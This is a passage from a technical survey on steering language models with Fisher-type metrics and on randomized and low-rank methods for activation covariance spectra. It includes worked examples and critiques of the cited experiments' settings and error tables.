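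To compute $G_\ell v$, the program computes $Jv$, then multiplies by $G$ and by $J^{\top}$. Two forward passes through the remaining layers can estimate $Jv$, one with a small multiple of $v$ added to the hidden state and one with it subtracted, and one backward pass multiplies by $J^{\top}$. From the middle of Gemma 2 9B, each pass involves roughly 4 billion parameters, or 8 billion operations for one token position. The three passes raise the total for a product from 3.7 billion operations to about 28 billion. Much of the computational load then comes from repeated differentiation, not from storing a matrix, as *FRInGe* (2026) points out for attribution in classifiers.

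Building $J$ explicitly takes $d$ backward passes, as for the Jacobian lens. That is about $2.9 \times 10^{13}$ operations per context, or 1.4 seconds at 20 trillion operations per second if the passes are batched well. A truncated metric takes only $K$ backward passes, because it requires only $J^{\top}B$.

### Dual steering at the last layer

Park and colleagues use the metric to improve steering. The usual method adds a concept's linear probe $\beta$ to the final hidden state $h$. Their method, dual steering, instead adds $\beta$ to the average row $\bar{w}_p$, so each small step $\Delta$ in $h$ satisfies $G\Delta = \varepsilon\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ sets the step size.

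Dual steering provably finds, among all hidden states with the same probe score $h \cdot \beta$, the one whose prediction diverges least from the original. If the prediction factorizes, so that the choice between "father" and "mother" is independent of everything else, dual steering changes the other probabilities as little as possible.

In the four-word example, solving $Gv = (2,0)$ for the gender direction gives $(2,-2)$ for every value of $q$ between 0 and 1. This is the same steering vector that $\Sigma_U^{-1}$ gives, because gender and language are independent in every prediction this model can make. In a real model, the relationship between the two may vary with context, and then the solutions differ. A ridge term also changes the solution. With $q = 0.00005$ and $\tau = 0.005$, it is $(1.99, -0.08)$, almost the uncorrected direction, because disturbing the French words at that point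 hardly affects the prediction.

Park and colleagues tested dual steering on Gemma 3 4B, using three verb-form concepts and English⇒French, and on MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions to images. They approximated $G$ from the top 20,000 of about 262,000 tokens and ran 20 conjugate gradient steps for each update. Ordinary and dual steering both reached the target concept, but dual steering kept the other probabilities closer to their original values. After a text ending in "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", ordinary steering toward third-person verbs moved probability to unrelated tokens such as "to", whereas dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains".

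The paper presents these results as curves, without summarizing the effect size, and the language results come from one model. Ordinary steering also did well for several concepts when $\beta$ was the difference between average hidden states, but it still changed the ranking of unrelated tokens. Park and colleagues acknowledge that predictions may not factorize, and their plots show that the probe score does not fully determine the concept's probability, although the theorem assumes it does. They leave intermediate layers to future work.

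### FishBack: steering from intermediate layers

In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extend the method to intermediate layers with the pullback metric. At layer $\ell$, the probe becomes $q = J^{\top}\beta$ and the steering direction is $(G_\ell + \tau I)^{-1}q$. They call the computation exact for GPT-2 Small, but their settings list truncation to 5,000 tokens. For Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, they keep 1,000 tokens, approximate $G_\ell$ by 50 directions using 140 products, and reuse the starting Jacobian for all 30 steering steps.

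They steered three verb forms toward four target probabilities between 0.3 and 0.9, and compared FishBack with each alternative only when both reached the target. The table gives the median ratio of each alternative's off-target KL divergence to FishBack's. CAA adds the difference between two class averages, and ActAdd adds the difference between two prompts' activations.

| Model and layers | CAA | ActAdd | Same procedure without the metric | Best of the baselines in each case |
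|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 3 to 11 | 1.42 | 6.52 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| Llama 3 8B, 8 and 16 | 2.22 | 3.50 | 1.79 | 1.64 |
| Qwen3 8B, 6 and 18 | 1.77 | 2.93 | 2.45 | 1.49 |

The fourth column is the most informative because it is meant to isolate the metric's contribution. The Qwen figure is less certain because the version without the metric reached only 23 to 36% of the targets.

The advantage mostly disappeared at about three quarters of the depth of the larger models, where only one of 18 comparisons was significant for Llama and two of 18 for Qwen. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a smaller condition number at that depth, which leaves less for the metric to correct. Another possible explanation is that the program's steps point further away from $q$ than the theory recommends. To guarantee progress, the program fixes the cosine between each step and $q$ at 0.5, whereas the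 solved directions at those layers had median cosines of 0.82 and 0.87 with $q$.

Using the output metric $G$ at an intermediate layer without the Jacobian worked worse than using the pullback metric. On GPT-2 Small and Qwen, it caused 1.35 to 3.56 times as much off-target divergence. The results for Llama were not significant, partly because $G$ without the Jacobian reached so few of the targets.

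Wang and colleagues justify keeping 50 directions on the grounds that the effective rank of $G_\ell$ in the larger models is low, between 3 and 6. But they computed this rank from the 50 directions they had kept, so it could not have exceeded 50. In GPT-2 Small, where they had the full spectrum, the median effective rank rose from 18 at layer 3 to 131 at layer 11.

They also describe forming the metric at a width of 4,096 as beyond practical memory and time limits "by orders of magnitude", but the matrix takes only 67 MB. Building the Jacobian once from the middle of Llama 3 8B takes about $2.9 \times 10^{13}$ operations. Rebuilding it at all 30 steps would take 43 seconds at 20 trillion operations per second. The Llama experiments took 10.8 GPU-hours for 450 cases, or 86 seconds per case. An exact run would probably have been feasible, at least on a subset, and would have directly tested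 the low-rank approximation and the frozen Jacobian.

### Predicting the advantage before steering

Picozzi applies $G_\ell$ either as the exact product over the full vocabulary with conjugate gradients or as the truncated metric with the Woodbury identity. To check the quadratic approximation, he made small changes to the activations of 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The measured KL divergence was between 0.948 and 1.224 times the predicted value in all 99 tests, with a median ratio of 1.000.

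The metric also predicts how much an analyst gains by using it. For an objective with gradient $q$, the disturbance that a direction $u$ causes per squared unit of progress is

$$\Pi(u) = \frac{u^{\top}G_\ell u}{(q \cdot u)^2}$$

The predicted advantage over Euclidean steering is $\Pi(q)$ divided by $\Pi(u)$, where $u = (G_\ell + \tau I)^{-1}q$. In the four-word example without a ridge term, this ratio is $1 + a$ for the gender direction. It is 2 when French and English are equally likely, and almost exactly 1 when the model gives French almost no probability.

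Across 3,515 measurements, the median ratio of measured to predicted advantage was 0.967. The prediction became less accurate for larger interventions, with average ratios of 0.918, 0.860 and 0.755 at the three sizes tested. Picozzi also followed longer paths, recomputing both directions after every step. For the same change in the objective, the Euclidean paths accumulated 11 to 127 times as much divergence.

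These factors are far larger than FishBack's 1.3 to 2.5, but the experiments differ. Picozzi's paths changed the log-odds by at most 0.4 nats, while raising a concept's probability from 50% to 90% requires a change of 2.2 nats. His path measure sums the divergence over all the small steps, whereas FishBack measures the divergence between the first and last predictions on off-target tokens. His programs also use the solved direction without fixing its angle to $q$. The two results are compatible if the advantage shrinks as interventions get larger, but neither study tests the other's conditions.

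Picozzi also estimated the eigenvalues of $G$ at the final layer without decomposing it. He first whitens the rows of $W_U$, up to an overall scale. Most whitened rows are nearly perpendicular, so each probable token contributes roughly one eigenvalue, equal to its probability times its squared distance from the average row. Sorting these values predicted the 8th to 32nd eigenvalues to within a typical factor of 1.15 to 1.23 in five model families that he had not used to design the method.

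The claim that models share this geometry rests on a different calculation, which does not use $G$ directly. For 200 sentence openings, Picozzi computed the Fisher–Rao distance between every pair of predictions:

$$d(p, p') = 2\arccos \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\,p'_i}$$

He then compared how different models ranked the pairs. The average rank correlation among ten models was 0.88, against 0.62 for cosine distances between middle-layer activations. This is good evidence that the models' predictions vary similarly across contexts, as one would expect of accurate models trained on similar text. It does not show that they compute those predictions in similar ways.

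Picozzi did not test the largest language models. Most runs used a single 32 GB GPU, which could fit the complete pullback calculation for models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, Picozzi computed output spectra and moved part of the pullback work to the CPU.

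## Randomized and low-rank approximations of covariance spectra

An analyst can approximate an activation covariance $\Sigma$ by computing its $k$ leading eigenvectors and ignoring or simplifying the rest, as FishBack does for the pullback Fisher metric. *Randomized Matrix Decompositions using R* (2016) states that this requires the matrix to have some low-rank structure. Activation spectra often have long tails, so whether the approximation is safe depends on how much the analyst's question involves the tail.

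### Randomized SVD, step by step

The standard method comes from Halko, Martinsson and Tropp (2009), in *Finding structure with randomness*. For a symmetric $d \times d$ matrix such as $\Sigma$, it has five steps:

1. Draw a test matrix $\Omega$ with $d$ rows and $m$ columns of independent Gaussian numbers, where $m$ is somewhat larger than $k$.
2. Compute $Y = \Sigma\Omega$.
3. Orthonormalize the columns of $Y$ to get a matrix $Q$ of perpendicular unit columns.
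4. Form the small $m \times m$ matrix $B = Q^{\top}\Sigma Q$ and decompose it as $\tilde U \tilde\Lambda \tilde U^{\top}$.
5. Return the $k$ largest values in $\tilde\Lambda$ and the matching columns of $Q\tilde U$.

For a matrix that isn't symmetric, step 4 takes the SVD of $Q^{\top}A$ instead. The method works because each column of $Y$ is a random mixture of eigenvectors, each multiplied by its eigenvalue, so the leading ones dominate. The trailing eigenvectors still add a small error to each column. A few extra columns compensate for this, and Halko and colleagues report that five or ten are often enough.

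When the eigenvalues fall slowly, the tail can obscure the leading directions. Power iterations reduce the tail's relative contribution by multiplying by the matrix several more times before step 3. For a symmetric matrix, $q$ power iterations mean computing $Y = \Sigma^{2q+1}\Omega$. In the four-token example, the covariance has 5 on the diagonal and 3 off it, and its leading eigenvalue is 8. If $\Omega$ is the single column $(1,0)$, one product gives $(5,3)$, and the variance along that direction is 7.65. One power iteration gives $(260,252)$, with a variance of 7.9985.

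Repeated products also lose small eigenvalues to rounding, so Halko and colleagues recommend orthonormalizing between products when high accuracy is needed. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a typical direction outside the first has less than a millionth of the first one's variance. Cubed, that ratio is far below what a 32-bit number can resolve next to 1. Removing the dominant direction first also helps when the data contain massive activations.

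### The error bound

With $m = 2k$ columns, the part of $\Sigma$ that $Q$ misses satisfies, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Sigma - QQ^{\top}\Sigma \rVert \;\le\; \left[1 + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d}{k-1}}\,\right]^{1/(2q+1)} \lambda_{k+1}$$

The norm is the largest singular value of the difference. No rank-$k$ approximation can have an error below $\lambda_{k+1}$, so the bracket measures how far the method may fall short of the optimum. At $d = 16{,}384$ and $k = 256$, the bracket equals 46 without power iterations, 3.6 with one and 2.2 with two.

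Suppose the $i$th eigenvalue is proportional to $1/i$. Then $\lambda_{257}$ is 0.39% of the largest eigenvalue, and the error bound is 18% of the largest eigenvalue without power iterations, 1.4% with one and 0.8% with two. The bound is useful only for eigenvalues larger than the bound itself, which are the first 5, 71 and 119 respectively. Keeping only the first $k$ directions can add another $\lambda_{k+1}$ to the error, although Halko and colleagues found the resulting bound pessimistic in practice.

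An unlucky random draw is a minor concern. With ten extra columns instead of 256, the average-case factor without power iterations is 929, and the probability that the error exceeds a bound about 25 times looser is at most $6 \times 10^{-10}$.

### A worked example at width 16,384

For one layer of Llama 3.1 405B, take $k = 256$, $m = 512$ and one power iteration. The program multiplies $\Sigma$ by a 512-column matrix four times, which takes 1.1 trillion operations. Orthonormalizing after each of the first three products and solving the small problem bring the total to about 1.2 trillion:

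| Computation on $\Sigma$ | Operations |
|---|---|
| Randomized SVD, 256 directions | 1.2 trillion |
| Cholesky factorization | 1.5 trillion |
| All eigenvalues | 6 trillion |
| All eigenvalues and eigenvectors | up to 20 trillion |

The practical speedup is larger than the ratio of operation counts. At 20 trillion operations per second, the randomized SVD would take 0.06 seconds, while the classical reduction takes at least 1.5 seconds because of memory traffic alone.

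Neither figure matters much for a single analysis. Building $\Sigma$ from a million tokens takes 540 trillion operations, so a full eigendecomposition adds at most 4%. Running the model on those tokens takes over a thousand times as many operations as building $\Sigma$. Randomized SVD is worth using when an analyst decomposes many matrices, or when it lets the program avoid building $\Sigma$.

### Methods that never form the matrix

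The product $\Sigma\Omega$ does not require $\Sigma$. A program can accumulate it from batches of activations $X_b$:

$$\Sigma\Omega = \frac{1}{N}\sum_b X_b^{\top}(X_b\Omega) - \mu(\mu^{\top}\Omega)$$

Multiplying $\Sigma$ by a 512-column matrix directly from the activations, without forming $\Sigma$, takes 34 million operations per token, against 537 million for updating the covariance. The result takes 34 MB instead of 1.07 GB. But each such multiplication requires a complete pass over the activations, and randomized SVD with $q$ power iterations needs $2q+2$ passes, or four when $q=1$. The analyst must either store 65.5 GB of activations or run the model four times, and the extra runs would take far more computation than forming the covariance matrix.

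A one-pass version skips the second look at the data. It keeps $\Omega$ and $Y = \Sigma\Omega$ and uses the Nyström approximation, in which $+$ denotes the pseudoinverse:

$$\Sigma \approx Y\,(\Omega^{\top}Y)^{+}\,Y^{\top}$$

This method is less accurate than two passes. From the starting vector $(1,0)$ in the four-token example, it estimates the leading eigenvalue as 6.8, whereas two passes gave 7.65.

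Lanczos iteration starts from a single vector. At each step, the program multiplies the latest vector by $\Sigma$, subtracts the product's components along the latest two vectors and scales the remainder to length 1. The coefficients from these steps form a small tridiagonal matrix whose eigenvalues approximate those of $\Sigma$, with the largest and smallest converging first. In the example, the first step gives an estimate of 5 and the second gives the exact eigenvalues, 8 and 2.

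Halko and colleagues acknowledge that Lanczos can be more accurate than randomized SVD for the same number of operations, but they object that it is numerically unstable and that its steps must run one after another. Rounding errors gradually make the vectors lose orthogonality, and the method then returns duplicates of eigenvalues it has already found. Programs correct this by orthogonalizing each new vector against all earlier ones. On a GPU, the sequential steps are the bigger problem. At width 16,384, running 512 steps takes a quarter of the arithmetic of the randomized SVD above, but it requires reading $\Sigma$ 512 times, which takes about 0.27 seconds at 2 terabytes per second.

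Frequent Directions is a deterministic one-pass method that adds each new activation vector as a row in a table of up to $2m$ rows. When the table is full, the program computes its SVD, subtracts the $(m+1)$th squared singular value from all the squared singular values, and drops every direction that reaches zero or below. This leaves at most $m$ rows and makes room for new tokens. Repeated subtractions remove rare directions and keep those that recur often.

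With $m = 1$ on the four centered tokens, the remaining row points along $(1,1)$, the correct direction, but gives a variance of 6 instead of 8. The method never overestimates the variance along any direction, and it underestimates it by at most $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma/(m+1)$, because every subtraction removes the same amount from at least $m+1$ directions. This bound is useful only for the leading directions, since at width 16,384 with $m = 256$ it is 64 times the average eigenvalue.

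| Method, width 16,384 | Passes over activations | Working memory | Forms $\Sigma$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact covariance | 1 | 1.07 GB | Yes |
| Randomized SVD, 512 columns, $q = 1$ | 4 | 67 MB | No |
| Nyström, 512 columns | 1 | 67 MB | No |
| Lanczos, 512 steps | 512 | 34 MB | No |
| Frequent Directions, 512 rows | 1 | 34 MB | No |

Lanczos and randomized SVD can also run on a stored $\Sigma$, which avoids the repeated passes. This is better for most analyses of one layer, because storing a gigabyte is easier than running the model several times.

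### The cross-covariance sketch in Fisher-aligned compression

The compression method of Shihab and colleagues needs covariances between activations and loss gradients, so it compresses both. Given $n$ activation vectors in a matrix $X$ and their gradients in $G$, the program draws two random $d \times m$ matrices $R_1$ and $R_2$ and computes $XR_1$ and $GR_2$. It then forms the $m \times m$ cross-covariance

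$$(XR_1)^{\top}(GR_2)$$

solves the eigenproblem in $m$ dimensions, and maps the solution back to $d$ dimensions. No step needs a $d \times d$ covariance. The stated cost falls from order $d^3$ to order $m^3 + ndm$.

How much this saves depends on $m$. Layers where activations and gradients vary together strongly get $m = \min(4k, d/2)$, and the others get $m = 2k$, which is meant to be smaller. But at the main setting, $k$ is half of $d$, so the first formula gives $d/2$ and the second gives $d$, which is no reduction. The results also cover 60% and 80% of full rank, where $k$ exceeds $d/2$ and a sketch with $d/2$ dimensions cannot supply $k$ independent directions. The experiments must have departed from the printed rule somewhere.

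With $m = d/2$, computing both sketches takes as much arithmetic as computing one exact covariance matrix. Forming all three sketched matrices takes 58% of the arithmetic needed for three exact ones, and solving the eigenproblem takes one eighth. These savings are useful but modest for a method meant to avoid a "prohibitive" amount of computation.

Mapping the solution back is a more serious problem. If the program multiplies each $m$-dimensional solution by $R_1$, the result lies in a random subspace that is independent of the activations. At $m = d/2$, such a subspace captures on average only half of the squared length of any direction. Randomized SVD avoids this problem because it multiplies by $\Sigma$ before choosing its subspace. Shihab and colleagues do not specify how they map the solution back. Their method beats ordinary SVD on factual questions (57.8% against 51.5% on the MMLU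 test for Mistral-7B at half rank), but the baselines do not include an exact version of the same method, so the results don't show how much accuracy the sketch loses.

### Inverting with $k$ directions and a constant

A matrix built from $k$ directions has no inverse, so it cannot whiten data by itself. The usual remedy assigns the average remaining variance to every other direction:

$$c = \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma - \sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i}{d-k}, \qquad \Sigma \approx Q_k\Lambda_kQ_k^{\top} + c\,(I - Q_kQ_k^{\top})$$

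Here $Q_k$ holds the leading eigenvectors and $\Lambda_k$ their eigenvalues. Because the two parts act on perpendicular subspaces, the inverse square root is just as simple:

$$\Sigma^{-1/2} \approx c^{-1/2}I + Q_k\left(\Lambda_k^{-1/2} - c^{-1/2}I\right)Q_k^{\top}$$

At width 16,384 with $k = 256$, the formula needs 17 MB of storage, and applying it to a vector takes 17 million operations instead of 537 million.

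Replacing the tail eigenvalues with a constant $c$ causes large errors in whitening. For the earlier spectrum with eigenvalues $1/i$, $c$ is 0.00026, which is the true eigenvalue of roughly the 3,880th direction. This is an excellent approximation of $\Sigma$, since no eigenvalue is off by more than 0.4% of the largest. But whitening divides each direction's variance by its approximate eigenvalue, so a tail direction with true variance $\lambda$ ends up with variance $\lambda/c$ instead of 1. That ratio falls from 15 at the 257th direction to 0.24 at the last one.

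In the last direction, an error in $\Sigma$ of 0.02% of the largest eigenvalue causes a 76% error in the inverse. Most whitened distances depend on such directions. If a vector has the same squared length along every eigenvector, the 256 directions that the approximation gets right contribute only 0.02% of its squared whitened length, and the approximate formula underestimates the total by 53%. Concept directions computed from hidden states tend to lean toward the directions with small eigenvalues, so this error affects the vectors that analysts care about.

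A ridge term makes the approximation much safer. With $\tau = 0.01$, or 1% of the largest eigenvalue, the tail eigenvalues have little effect compared with $\tau$. The approximate inverse is 35% too large at the 257th direction and 2% too small at the last. The formula therefore suits partial whitening, which mainly scales down the leading directions. The exact matrix is the better choice for whitening the tail as well, because a Cholesky factorization takes only about a quarter more arithmetic than the randomized SVD.

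### What each measure needs

| Quantity | Part of the spectrum it needs | Suitable computation |
|---|---|---|
| Principal directions | $k$ leading eigenvectors | Randomized SVD or Lanczos |
| Share of variance in the top $k$ | $k$ eigenvalues and the trace | The same, plus the diagonal of $\Sigma$ |
| Participation ratio | Trace and Frobenius norm only | One pass over the entries of $\Sigma$ |
| Spectral entropy, effective rank | All eigenvalues | Full eigenvalue routine, or stochastic Lanczos |
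| Inverse, full whitening | The tail, with its eigenvectors | Cholesky or full eigendecomposition |

The participation ratio is easy to estimate without forming $\Sigma$. The trace is the average squared length of the centered vectors. For the Frobenius norm, let $z$ be a vector of random signs. The squared length of $\Sigma z$ equals $\lVert\Sigma\rVert_F^2$ on average, so we can estimate the squared norm by averaging the squared lengths of the columns of a one-pass sketch. In the four-token example, $z = (1,1)$ gives 128 and $z = (1,-1)$ gives 8, which average to the correct value, 68. With 512 columns, the standard error of this estimate is at most about 6%, and much smaller when many directions share the variance.

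Spectral entropy is harder because each small eigenvalue contributes a little and there are thousands of them. Stochastic Lanczos estimates the total without finding the eigenvalues one by one. Write the entropy as the trace of $f(\Sigma)$, where $f(\lambda) = -\frac{\lambda}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}\log\frac{\lambda}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$. For a vector of random signs, $z^{\top}f(\Sigma)z$ has the right average. Running Lanczos from $z$ gives a small tridiagonal matrix with eigenvalues $\theta_j$, and

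$$z^{\top}f(\Sigma)z \approx d\sum_j t_j^2 f(\theta_j)$$

where $t_j$ is the first entry of the $j$th unit eigenvector of the small matrix. The program averages this over several choices of $z$. For a spectrum with a participation ratio of 1,000, ten vectors bring the standard error from the random signs down to 1.4% or less. Ten runs of 50 steps use 500 products with $\Sigma$, about as many as one run that looks for leading eigenvalues, and the ten runs can proceed in parallel.

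### NerVE's accuracy test on GPT-2

Jha and Reagen compared exact spectra with estimates that take less computation, using a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 they trained on Python code. Each covariance matrix is 3,072 by 3,072. They either computed the matrix from 5 to 50% of the tokens in a batch, or used all the tokens but found only 256 or 512 eigenvalues, with randomized SVD or Lanczos.

Two other measures supplement entropy and participation ratio. Early enrichment measures how concentrated a spectrum is in its largest eigenvalues, from 0 when all eigenvalues are equal to nearly 1 when one direction holds all the variance. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the normalized spectra before and after the block's nonlinear function. The table gives the percentage error of each estimate relative to the full calculation.

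| Estimate | Entropy, before | Entropy, after | Participation ratio, before | Participation ratio, after | Early enrichment, before | Early enrichment, after | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of tokens | 1.0 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 16.7 | 0.4 | 20.7 | 21.5 |
| 10% of tokens | 0.5 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 10.2 | 0.1 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| 25% of tokens | 0.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 33.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
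| 50% of tokens | 0.4 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 30.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Randomized SVD, rank 256 | 50.7 | 63.7 | 90.4 | 94.9 | 4.2 | 35.7 | 67.5 |
| Randomized SVD, rank 512 | 50.1 | 61.0 | 90.2 | 94.8 | 1.6 | 38.6 | 63.2 |
| Lanczos, rank 256 | 7.9 | 28.8 | 18.0 | 68.4 | 38.8 | 30.5 | 81.1 |
| Lanczos, rank 512 | 1.7 | 19.3 | 3.6 | 53.9 | 26.3 | 28.8 | 70.5 |

They also checked whether each estimate still tracked the model's validation loss during training. The full-batch column comes from their main experiments on the same architecture.

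| Correlation with loss | Full batch | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | Rand. SVD 256 | Rand. SVD 512 | Lanczos 256 | Lanczos 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, before | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.97 | −0.97 | −0.97 | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Entropy, after | −0.87 | −0.34 | −0.38 | −0.33 | −0.36 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Participation ratio, before | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.92 | −0.92 | −0.91 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.90 |
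| Participation ratio, after | −0.94 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.05 | −0.24 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

Jha and Reagen recommend that analysts who need to reduce computation drop tokens rather than eigenvalues. They advise keeping at least 10% of the tokens, and using the full batch for correlations after the nonlinearity. No shortcut saved much time on a model of this size, so their advice matters mainly for wider models, where the oddities in the two tables become important.

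### More tokens, larger errors

After the nonlinearity, the error in the participation ratio is 10.2% with a tenth of the tokens and about three times as large with a quarter or a half. Sampling alone should produce the opposite pattern. Training covers 2.1 billion tokens in 41,000 steps, or about 51,200 tokens per batch. At the end of training, the median layer has a participation ratio of 1,002. For a random subset of $n$ of the $N$ tokens in a batch, the finite-sample formula of Chun and colleagues becomes

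$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_n} \approx \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_N} + \frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{N}$$

This predicts errors of 27%, 15%, 5.5% and 1.9% for subsets of 5, 10, 25 and 50%. The measured errors are roughly as large as predicted at 5 and 10%, but six times the prediction at 25% and sixteen times at 50%. Tokens of unequal length would raise all four predictions without changing their order.

The other measures suggest that sampling noise mainly disturbs the leading eigenvalues, rather than the middle and tail of the spectrum as Jha and Reagen suggest. Entropy and early enrichment, which reflect the whole spectrum, are within 1.5% at the larger subsets. If a single direction gained about 2% of the total variance, the participation ratio would fall from 1,002 to about 700, while the entropy would change by less than 1%. A few tokens with extreme activations could cause such a shift.

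The correlations suggest why the shift appears at some subset sizes and not at others. For entropy after the nonlinearity, the correlation stays between −0.33 and −0.38 from 5 to 50% of the tokens and is −0.87 with all of them. If sampling noise had weakened the correlations, they would recover as the sample grew, so something other than the number of tokens must differ between the full-batch result and the rest. The most natural explanation is that each setting came from its own training run, or that the correlations cover different checkpoints. A correlation over one run depends heavily on which checkpoints it includes, because the loss falls steeply at the start and slowly afterward.

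If so, the experiment mixes sampling error with differences between runs, and the 30% figures are no reason to prefer a tenth of the tokens to half. Computing every estimate from the same saved batches would isolate the sampling error.

### Why the low-rank estimates failed

Lanczos and randomized SVD failed for different reasons. The Lanczos errors after the nonlinearity are about what truncation alone would cause, even with exact eigenvalues. If a program keeps only $k$ eigenvalues and divides them by their own sum, the participation ratio cannot exceed $k$. For a layer with a true participation ratio of 1,002, the estimate is therefore at least 74% too low at rank 256 and 49% too low at rank 512. The reported errors, which combine layers in an unstated way, are 68% and 54%.

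Such a cap can hide a real difference. In the same paper, GPT-2 has a median participation ratio of 1,002 with normalization before each block and 240 with normalization after it. A rank-256 approximation would reduce the first figure to at most 256 and nearly eliminate the fourfold difference. The trace and Frobenius norm of the covariance matrix give both values exactly, without a decomposition.

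Truncation does not explain the randomized SVD. At equal rank, an accurate routine should agree with Lanczos, but before the nonlinearity the two differ enormously, with errors of 90.2% and 3.6% at rank 512. Poor convergence can't account for the gap either. The eigenvalues $\mu_i$ that a randomized SVD returns are never larger than the true ones, so

$$\mathrm{PR}_{\text{est}} = \frac{(\sum_i\mu_i)^2}{\sum_i\mu_i^2} \;\ge\; \frac{(\sum_i\mu_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2} = s^2\,\mathrm{PR}$$

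where $s$ is the share of the total variance that the method captured. An estimate 90.2% too low means that $s$ was at most 31%. Yet the Lanczos result implies that the top 512 directions hold at least 96% of the variance, if one treats the reported averages as a single spectrum. A subspace of 512 directions picked blindly would capture 17%. By the standard theory, a random sketch of the activations with 512 columns should capture at least 64% on average, even without power iterations.

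Normalization does not explain these figures. Dividing by the full trace instead of the sum of the 512 eigenvalues would make the participation ratio less than 4% too high.

The most likely explanation is an implementation error, and two errors fit the pattern. One is squaring the singular values that a low-rank SVD routine returns for a covariance matrix. Squaring is necessary when the input is the activation matrix, but the singular values of a covariance matrix are already its eigenvalues, so squaring them exaggerates the largest ones. For example, a spectrum with one eigenvalue of 8 and 255 eigenvalues of 1 has a participation ratio of 217, which drops to 23 if the program squares the eigenvalues first. The other possible error is a missing centering step, which would add one large eigenvalue for the mean.

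Either mistake would leave a few directions dominant, so doubling the rank would change almost nothing, and the reported error does fall only from 94.9% to 94.8%. Either mistake could also explain why the randomized SVD appears far more accurate than Lanczos on early enrichment before the nonlinearity, with errors of 4.2% and 38.8% respectively at rank 256. The true spectrum there is already concentrated in the leading directions, so a spectrum that is much too steep still gives a value close to the correct one.

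Jha and Reagen do not report the number of power iterations, the number of extra columns or the normalization they used, so we cannot settle the matter from their paper alone. Comparing the ten largest eigenvalues from the randomized routine with the exact ones, on a single covariance matrix, would settle it. If the routine had squared the eigenvalues, their ratios would be squared too. If it had skipped the centering, only the largest eigenvalue would be far too large.
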